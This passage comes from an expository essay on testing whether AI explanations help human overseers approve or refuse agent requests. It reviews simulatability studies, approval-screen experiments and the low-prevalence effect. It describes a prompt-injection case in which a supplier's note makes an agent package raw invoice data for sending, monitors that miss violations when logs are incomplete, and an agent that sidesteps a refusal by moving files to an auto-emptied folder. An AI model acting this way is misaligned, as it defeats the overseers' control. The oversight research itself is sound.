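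Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what happens inside a model. All three read *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into features, each with a short label. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, could consult a tool up to five times before estimating the probability that a claim was true.

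None of the tools improved the predictor's score, which is the chance that it rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

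The tools changed Opus's answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the description of an unrelated tool, where it was a default value. The predictor read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations, which referred to famous streamers, and wrongly concluded that changing the default value would make no difference.

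The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour in only three of a sample of 479 claims where the edit did matter. They usually mentioned both, but the predictor had to guess whether one had caused the other. An explanation of a deference query can leave out the same link. An overseer who reads that an archive is old and that the agent proposes to delete it still doesn't know whether the agent would propose to delete a new one.

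The result covers only tools that read activations, and only behaviour that a clean edit can explain. The comparison was also demanding, because the predictor was a strong model that had read the whole transcript. An overseer with only a one-line prompt and a minute to review it has far less information, so an explanation might help them a lot even if it adds nothing to the transcript.

### When models replace people as predictors

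Most of these experiments use models as predictors because people are slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues found some support for this, since GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers, a model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues asked readers what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth's volunteers could use any hunch about how GPT-4 would behave.

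Another substitute for people is a model that learns from the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training one model with explanations and another without them, and comparing how accurately the two predict the model under study. This may give different results from showing explanations to a ready-made predictor. Hong and Roth tried both approaches in their comparison of explanation types, and the results agreed well for step-by-step reasoning, but their correlation was weak or negative for the template attributions.

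A more basic problem is that a model asked to predict the AI may ignore the explanation and do the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied models that predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. A predictor given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

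A predictor that matches all of the classifier's right answers must also match 40% of its mistakes to score 0.7. Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictor mostly classified the texts itself. It would then have made many of the same errors as the classifier, probably because the same ambiguous texts misled both. Balancing the cases guards against a predictor that always classifies correctly, but not against one that makes the same mistakes as the model it is predicting.

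Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method summarised the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. The first explanation is more informative, yet predictors scored 0.712 on average with either method. Predictors generally scored lower when explicitly told to imitate the classifier even if they disagreed with it.

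Hiding the class names stops the predictor from classifying the texts directly. If the possible answers are "Class 0", "Class 1" and "Class 2", the predictor has to work out what each one means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues made a dummy explanation that only linked each label to its hidden name, such as "Class 0" to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier made its decisions, yet it beat every concept-based method they tested. Removing the exact names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a synonym or description could also reveal them.

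They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden names, so that a method has to do better than a leak. Testers should include more of the cases the model gets wrong, since these reveal more about how it differs from a predictor that just does the task. Explanations slightly helped three of the four predictors they compared but not the fourth, so they advise using several predictors, favouring the more capable ones, and reporting each separately. They also ask testers to do enough repeated runs for stable estimates and to report the size and statistical significance of each effect. Their own predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so a stronger model might make better use of explanations.

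Their last recommendation is to choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks. Explanations helped most clearly when the classifier had to separate similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, and predictors did poorly without help. In a test built around the archive, a predictor could guess from general knowledge that a careful agent will keep tax records, but not how the agent will treat files from the harbour project under a rule that exists only in that company. A correct prediction about the harbour files is therefore better evidence that the explanation conveyed something.

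## Whether predicting the AI is enough to answer its question

An overseer who can predict how the agent will treat the harbour files has learned something about the agent, but the agent's request is about the archive. The argument against using simulation to evaluate explanations of deference queries has three premises.

1. A deference query asks which answer has the best consequences.
2. A simulation test measures how well the overseer knows what the AI will output.
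3. The query already states what the AI proposes to do.

If all three hold, an overseer can get a perfect simulation score and still lack the knowledge needed to answer the query. The overseer doesn't have to predict that the agent will propose deleting the archive, because the proposal is already on the screen, but still doesn't know whether the law requires the company to keep it.

An overseer can score well at predicting an AI without knowing how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs, using highlights that were supposed to mark the part of each graph the AI relied on. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more classifications. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Such a person may keep predicting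 well until they see a graph that the AI's pattern and their own would classify differently.

An overseer can predict what an AI will propose without knowing whether to approve it. For example, a perfectly predictable agent might propose deleting every archive nobody has opened for five years, on the false grounds that the law never requires a company to keep records longer than that. Two overseers read this explanation and correctly predict what the agent will propose for a hundred other folders. One knows the law, spots the mistake and refuses, while the other approves. Their simulation scores are identical, so the test can't detect that only one of them knew enough to make the right decision.

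Suppose nobody can predict an adviser's recommendations, and that given the same folder twice, it may recommend deleting it once and keeping it once. Today it recommends deleting the archive and attaches a list of the contents and the regulation that covers them. The overseer sees that the archive contains last year's payroll records, reads that the company must keep such records for seven years, and refuses. The overseer would do badly on a simulation test but has the knowledge the decision requires.

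These cases show that an overseer can have one kind of knowledge without the other, but not how often this happens. If explanations that improved prediction nearly always improved decisions too, simulation could be an easier substitute for measuring decisions. Two sets of experiments compared predictions with decisions directly.

### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple model. One version used two features:

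price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight features. Some participants saw the formula for their version, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions made the same predictions after rounding, with one exception. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

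The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. For each of 12 apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it counted every bathroom at full value. One was a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. The two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of that.

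People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model, but this didn't lead them to use it better. On the ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, even though most people would have done better by accepting its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, seeing either formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistake, and they stayed closer to its inflated price than people who saw no formula.

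A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

People who saw the eight-feature formula also stayed closer to the inflated price, even though they were the worst at predicting the model. The results therefore don't support the idea that being able to predict a model makes people accept its mistakes. Both groups saw a screen full of numbers, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information kept people from noticing the odd layout. They also suspected *anchoring*, in which a number that people have just seen or stated pulls their next estimate towards it. Someone who had correctly predicted a price of $1.5 million might have been reluctant to move far from it.

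In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw any model, then revised their estimates with its help. This time, seeing the formula did no detectable harm, perhaps because people had already noticed the extra bathrooms. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

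Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. On the ordinary apartments, this measure also did not differ significantly between people who saw the simplest formula and people who saw only the more complex model's predictions.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step in which participants predicted the model's output. Seeing the formula still made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, so anchoring on their own predictions can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

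The warning contained a fact about the apartment and nothing about how the model worked, and it helped people more than the full formula did. The researchers also used it to ask people to take the unusual layout into account, so some may have adjusted their estimates just because they were told to. The equivalent in a deference query would be a note that this archive, unlike the others on the list, contains payroll records.

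### The fat content of meals

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two styles of explanation in a prediction task and then in a decision task. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it misjudged 6 of 24 meals. One style showed four photos of meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

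In the prediction task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either style of explanation, so a tester who relied on this task would have had no reason to choose one style over the other.

In the decision task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Those without an AI were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 68% with the AI's recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. The two styles gave similar results when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong:

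| | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding, when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People could see an error at a glance by comparing the plate with the photos, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

Only 65 people saw the explanations in the decision task, and each encountered just three AI errors per style. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

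There was no significant difference in overall decision accuracy either. Because the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, the figures in the table average out at about 74% for the photos and 73% for the ingredient lists. The differences between the rates in the table matter more when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an agent makes 100 deletion requests, 25 of them for legally protected archives, and overseers approve and refuse at the rates in the table. If each safe deletion gains 10 and each unsafe one loses 100, overseers with photos would lose 340 and overseers with ingredient lists would lose about 690, so both groups would do better by refusing every request.

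Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because they demanded different amounts of attention. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI from it, but they can skim or ignore it when making their own decision. After the prediction task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed photos, but after the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though the lists were worse at helping them catch errors.

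A smaller study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them engage with the explanations. Eight preferred the photos, as most people had in the prediction task. A simulation test may therefore show what overseers can learn from an explanation when they have to study it, but overstate what they learn when they have a decision to make.

### Evidence from language models

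Both sets of experiments used systems much simpler than today's agents. There appears to be no direct replication in which people both predict a language model's behavior from its explanations and decide whether to accept its proposals, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question.

The closest parallel is research on predicting when a model will be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people descriptions of the kinds of questions that GPT-3.5 tended to get right or wrong, but the teaching didn't help them answer more questions correctly with the model's assistance. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, reused the questions and descriptions but asked their 20 participants only whether they would use the model for each question. After the teaching, 18 of them were better at anticipating the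 model's failures.

The same teaching therefore looked useless by one measure and effective by the other. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may recognise that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. In a quiz, that person still has to guess. An overseer who suspects a deletion is unsafe can refuse it without knowing what the agent should do instead, so anticipating errors may be more useful in an approval prompt than in a quiz.

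Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose on average but fell sharply on some kinds of questions. On questions about moral scenarios, it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the teaching, and the study had no untaught group for comparison.

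Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of a program that forecast a household's electricity use. Language models wrote the explanations, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, including two simulation tests. They seemed to make readers worse at one task, which was to flag forecasts based on inputs unlike the data the program had learned from. A tester who ran only the simulation tests would have concluded that the explanations were useless and missed that they could do harm.

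People can also follow how an AI's reasoning is organised without being able to check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Participants were most likely to report a point where the approach changed (64%) when the reasoning presented a general template and then applied it to the problem, but they located a planted error in that format only 52% of the time. With plain step-by-step reasoning, 58% reported a change of approach, and participants located the error 95% of the time. Each figure comes from at most 50 judgements, the planted errors differed between formats, and participants who reported a change of approach may not have identified one correctly.

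Explanations from language models can still improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% right when they also saw its explanation, more than the AI's own 60%. An LSAT question contains what a reader needs to check the argument, so people could use the explanation without knowing how the model behaved elsewhere.

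### Predictions that could change the answer

The argument against simulation is strongest when a query is about a single, fully described action. Many queries are broader, and for those, predicting the consequences includes predicting what the AI will do.

The third premise fails when the proposal is vague. If the agent asks to "use the forum", it might then read a thread or post private code, and the overseer has to predict which.

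Approval can also cover later actions. Suppose the overseer has confirmed that the archive is safe to delete, so deleting it is worth 10. The prompt offers approval for this deletion only or for all deletions in this session. If the agent would go on to delete five more archives, each with a 20% chance of being protected and therefore an expected loss of 12, the broader approval is worth 10 − 5 × 12 = −50. If it would delete only duplicates of files that the company keeps elsewhere, the broader approval may be the better choice. A relevant test would therefore have the overseer predict which other folders the agent will delete under the same permission. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which 29 people predicted an agent's next move in a search-and-rescue simulation, first without an explanation and then with one.

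The overseer may also need to predict what happens after a refusal. In the archive example, refusing is worth 0 because the archive stays where it is. But if the agent would respond by moving the archive to a temporary folder that the system empties every night, the archive would be deleted just as if the overseer had approved. The overseer should then give a broader instruction or take over the job.

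Even for a single action, the AI's proposal can be evidence about the case if the overseer knows when the AI makes such proposals. Suppose the overseer's estimate of 20% doesn't yet take the proposal into account. The agent checks the law fairly well, so it proposes deleting 90% of unprotected archives and only 5% of protected ones. Given that it has proposed deleting this archive, the chance that the law protects it is

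(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

This is well below 9%, the threshold under which approving is better. Now suppose the agent considers only when somebody last opened an archive, and proposes deleting 90% of both protected and unprotected archives. Its proposal then gives no information about whether the law protects an archive, so the chance stays at 20% and the overseer should refuse. With these payoffs, the overseer should approve only if the agent proposes deleting protected archives less than 40% as often as unprotected ones.

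The most useful counterfactual question is therefore whether the agent would still have proposed the deletion if the law had protected the archive. Asking whether it would have done so if somebody had opened the archive last week tests a different part of its behaviour, and a correct prediction there might not help the overseer. A tester can answer the first question by adding a legal notice to a copy of the files and running the agent again.

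In the apartment experiments, the researchers could see from the formula that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. Participants had the same formula but were busy estimating prices. Knowledge of how an AI works may help most when people have time to search for its weak points and someone then uses what they find to warn about the case at hand.

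The changed cases also have to stay close to the original. Otherwise, as Mayne and colleagues point out, people may need to know other beliefs of the model that aren't in its explanation.

Finally, an average score can hide a mistake in the prediction that matters. Suppose a test has ten folders, one of them under legal protection, and the agent would propose deleting all ten. An overseer who expects it to spare only the protected one scores 90%. Because of that mistake, the overseer could take the agent's next proposal to delete an archive as evidence that the archive is safe to delete.

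## Testing whether the overseer catches bad requests

A more direct test gives overseers a mixture of good and bad requests instead of asking them for predictions about the agent. A request counts as bad if someone who knew all the relevant facts would refuse it. The tester usually knows which requests are bad because the tester wrote them. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of bad requests the overseers approve, and the *legitimate approval rate* is the share of good requests they approve.

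Suppose a tester prepares 100 deletion requests like the one for the archive, and the law protects 20 of the archives. With a bare prompt, a sensible overseer refuses every request, because approving loses 12 on average. The unsafe and legitimate approval rates are then both 0%. If the agent correctly explains whether the law covers each archive, the overseer can approve the 80 good requests and refuse the rest. This raises the legitimate approval rate to 100% but leaves the unsafe approval rate at 0%, so a tester who looked only at unsafe approvals would conclude that the explanation had achieved nothing. The tester needs both rates, because an overseer who approves everything also has a legitimate approval rate of 100%.

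Regulators may need tests like this because Article 14 of the European AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check for such oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists. Finding out whether overseers notice bad outputs requires a trial, which costs far more, and its results may not apply to other settings.

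### Telling requests apart and being ready to approve

An explanation can lower the unsafe approval rate by helping overseers tell bad requests from good ones, or just by making them warier of every request. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, separates these effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

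The theory assumes that each request gives the overseer some impression of how safe it is. Good requests seem safer on average, but some bad requests seem safer than some good ones. The overseer approves any request that seems safer than a threshold. If the impressions of good and bad requests form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the overseer can tell good requests from bad ones. This distance is called *d′* ("d-prime").

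Both quantities follow from the approval rates. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

readiness to approve = ½ × [z(legitimate approval rate) + z(unsafe approval rate)]

Researchers usually call the second quantity the *criterion*, and its sign depends on which answer they count as a "yes". If an overseer approves a random 10% of requests, both rates are 10%, so d′ is 0 and readiness is −1.28. Approving a random 90% instead raises readiness to +1.28 but leaves d′ at 0. *z* is infinite for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before using the formulas.

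### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests screens for requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved the recipient, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

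Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also quoted the user's original instructions and listed every earlier event in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of approving. In the invoice scenario, it stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting events, and participants had to judge whether the action broke the user's rule.

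Each screen produced 120 decisions about unsafe requests and 120 about legitimate ones. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to those counts.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | Readiness to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
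| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

For the last screen, *z*(85.8%) is 1.07 and *z*(24.2%) is −0.70. The difference between them is 1.77, and half their sum is 0.19.

People with more informative screens told the requests apart better, but they also became less ready to approve requests of either kind. If readiness had fallen from 0.75 to 0.19 while d′, the measure of how well they told requests apart, had stayed at 1.26, the unsafe approval rate would have dropped to about 33% and the legitimate approval rate to about 79%. Caution alone could therefore have produced about 22 of the 31 points by which unsafe approvals fell, but legitimate approvals would have fallen further than they did.

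The rise in d′ is also less certain than the fall in readiness. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the margin of error on the change in d′ between the plainest screen and the last one is about ±0.54, slightly more than the change itself. The fall in readiness is about twice its margin of error. The study is therefore strong evidence that people approved fewer unsafe requests, but weaker evidence that they got better at recognising them.

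The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organising the facts helps. Participants approved 39 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the consequence screen. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. The researchers did not preregister their analyses (publicly commit to them before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

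### Explanations that shift only the threshold

Overall accuracy can hide a change in how readily people say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence with an AI's help but got no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed.

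Approval prompts also contain a recommendation, and adding an explanation could make overseers even more likely to approve, or less likely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that explanations made language models acting as overseers less likely to approve. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and some recommendations came with an account of the checks the recommending AI had supposedly made, such as "Checked 'budget'".

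The overseers caught more than 98% of the bad recommendations with or without this account, but they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones without it and 60% with a detailed version. Qwen3-Next's rate of wrongful rejection rose from 58% to 96%, while those of two Claude models changed little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the overseers' threshold for rejecting a recommendation but not d′, which measures how well they distinguish good recommendations from bad. However, the overseers missed so few bad recommendations that the estimates of d′ depend on a handful of cases.

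The overseers wrongly rejected requests partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When each review included the restaurant's name, Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. An agent that quotes a seven-year retention rule without saying which archives the rule covers could cause the same kind of wrong rejection.

### When few requests are unsafe

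With Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, participants refused 91 unsafe requests and 17 legitimate ones, so 84% of their refusals were right. That figure depends on half the requests being unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe in practice and people approved each kind at the same rates, overseers would see 100 unsafe requests in every 10,000 and catch about 76 of them. They would also refuse about 1,400 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, so only about 5% of their refusals would be right.

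Compared with the short description, the consequence screen would catch 31 more unsafe requests and cause about 580 more wrong refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy would be a poor guide. In the study, participants were right about 80.8% of requests with the consequence screen and 68.3% with the short description. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, the short description would score higher, at 91% compared with 86% for the consequence screen, but approving every request would score 99%.

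The approval rates probably wouldn't stay the same either, because people often miss things they rarely see. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets, and according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when they appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of them. Part of the reason is that people search less thoroughly when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects before giving up.

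*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change detectably. Professional screeners and radiologists were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published.

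Suppose overseers who use the consequence screen react to a low rate of unsafe requests in the same way. If their d′ stays at 1.77 but their readiness to approve returns to 0.75, they would approve about 45% of unsafe requests instead of 24%. In 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, they would catch about 55 of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 500 legitimate ones. A test in which half the requests are unsafe would overstate both the share of unsafe requests they catch and the share of legitimate ones they refuse.

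It can be sensible for an overseer to approve more readily when unsafe requests are rare. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who choose whether to follow an AI's advice. Accepting more of it improves their results when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can worsen them when it is less accurate. Reusing a test's results at a different rate of unsafe requests is therefore a problem, because the readiness to approve that suits a 50% rate doesn't suit a 1% rate.

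In visual search, people tend to count fewer things as targets when real ones are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets when real ones became rare. Reading an approval prompt is a different task, and overseers often don't learn whether an approval was a mistake, so the direction and size of their shift are uncertain. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of unsafe requests, which would measure the shift directly.

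### What planted errors cannot show

Planting bad requests makes the rate of unsafe requests artificial, but testers know the right answers, so they can count every planted request the overseer wrongly approves. Testers could avoid the artificial rate by studying real requests, but they would miss any bad request the overseer approved if nobody noticed the harm.

Airports have for years tested screeners with *threat image projection*, software that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and airports use it to find screeners who need more training. A company could likewise slip made-up deletion requests into an overseer's queue and block the deletion if the overseer approves it.

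Planting bad requests also makes them more common, which can change how well people spot them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted trials that all contained a T raised the overall share to 25%, and students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Planting can therefore be a useful safeguard, but the results don't measure how many bad requests the same people would catch without it.

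In another of their experiments, students searched for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. If the same holds for approval prompts, planting requests to delete protected archives would do little to help overseers notice an agent about to post private code on a forum.

Earlier research on planted targets had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that helped was to include short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also made people report more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false reports, although these were very rare in all their conditions. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*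 found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible placement. A screener could score well by noticing the artefacts. An overseer might similarly recognise a made-up request by its odd file names. Also, testers can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of.

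Most tests put the evidence in front of the overseer, which is perhaps their most important limitation. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant task, the review that exposed the bad recommendation was always visible. The high catch rate shows that the overseers used evidence they could see, but not that they would catch an error if the AI left that evidence out.

Hossain and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, since the consequence screen always described the events correctly. In real use, a program that monitors the agent has to work out the consequence. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When part of the activity record was missing, it detected only about 64% of the violations that built up over several steps. A reviewer could then approve an unsafe request after reading an accurate description of the events the monitor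 had recorded. Hossain and colleagues suggest a further study with some deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. In the archive example, a tester could remove the auditor's letter from the agent's explanation and see whether overseers ask about legal holds before approving.

### Refusing for the right reason

An overseer can refuse a bad request without knowing what is wrong with it. Suppose an overseer refuses to delete a legally protected archive because it is unusually large. The refusal prevents the damage and counts as a catch in the test, but the same overseer may later approve the deletion of a small archive that is also legally protected.

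*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and expert topics such as law and Lojban, an invented language. Each contains long solutions that experts have checked, with notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. A judge first decides whether a solution is correct or flawed, then has to identify the flaw.

Locating a flaw is often harder than detecting that there is one. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding which solutions were flawed, but worse at identifying the errors. In other tests, judges assessed arguments about whether a computer program was correct. Human experts had an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1 at deciding whether the arguments were accurate. F1 combines the share of sound arguments that a judge accepts with the share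 of accepted arguments that are sound. The experts identified the specific problem in only 60% of the faulty arguments. The two scores use different scales, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much harder it is to locate a flaw.

The hardest arguments had the right verdict about the program but the wrong reasons for it. Experts identified the problem in 26% of these, and the best model in 40%. Similarly, in a deference query, an agent might say an archive is safe to delete because nobody has opened it for six years, when it is actually safe because no law covers it. An overseer who accepts that argument gives the right answer this time but learns a bad rule for later requests.

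Some of the difficulty may come from the scoring, because experts often described the same error in different ways and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that introduced flaws are somewhat artificial, so they may differ from the errors of a model trying to deceive its judge.

For approval prompts, testers can ask every overseer who refuses a request to explain what is wrong with it, and count *right-reason* refusals separately. When Chen and colleagues did this, the overseers named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet in 98% of their catches. Hossain and colleagues also measured comprehension, which rose from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the consequence screen. This suggests that people were not just growing more suspicious. But these are averages over all requests, so they don't show how many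 refusals were based on the right facts. Overseers can also pass on the reason for a refusal to stop the agent from trying another route to the same result.

### Overseers who know the AI is usually right

In real use, overseers have some idea of how reliable the agent is, and this can affect how they treat evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI answered three quarters of the two-choice questions correctly.

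In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, then questioned the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but someone who had accepted all the AI's original answers without reading further would have scored 75%. People could partly tell when the AI was wrong, since they moved towards its answer less in those cases than when it was right.

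Half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they were more often right on the questions where the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, a prompt that gives the best case for refusing as well as for approving could help overseers catch bad requests, a benefit that a tester would miss by reporting only overall accuracy.

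The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they received an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers got 73% of the questions right with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on the list would steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

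After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. People who found support for one of the AI's claims may have treated it as support for the conclusion. In the archive example, an overseer might confirm that nobody has opened the archive for six years and then feel more confident that it is safe to delete, without learning anything about the law.

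Ten people did the same research without seeing an AI's answer and got 73% right, about the same as the 106 people who had the AI's help. Two of the ten did better than everyone who had help, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to establish whether the AI's answers helped or hurt, but it is still worth comparing an explanation with what overseers could learn by searching the files themselves.

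## What it means to ask what an overseer would have decided with full information

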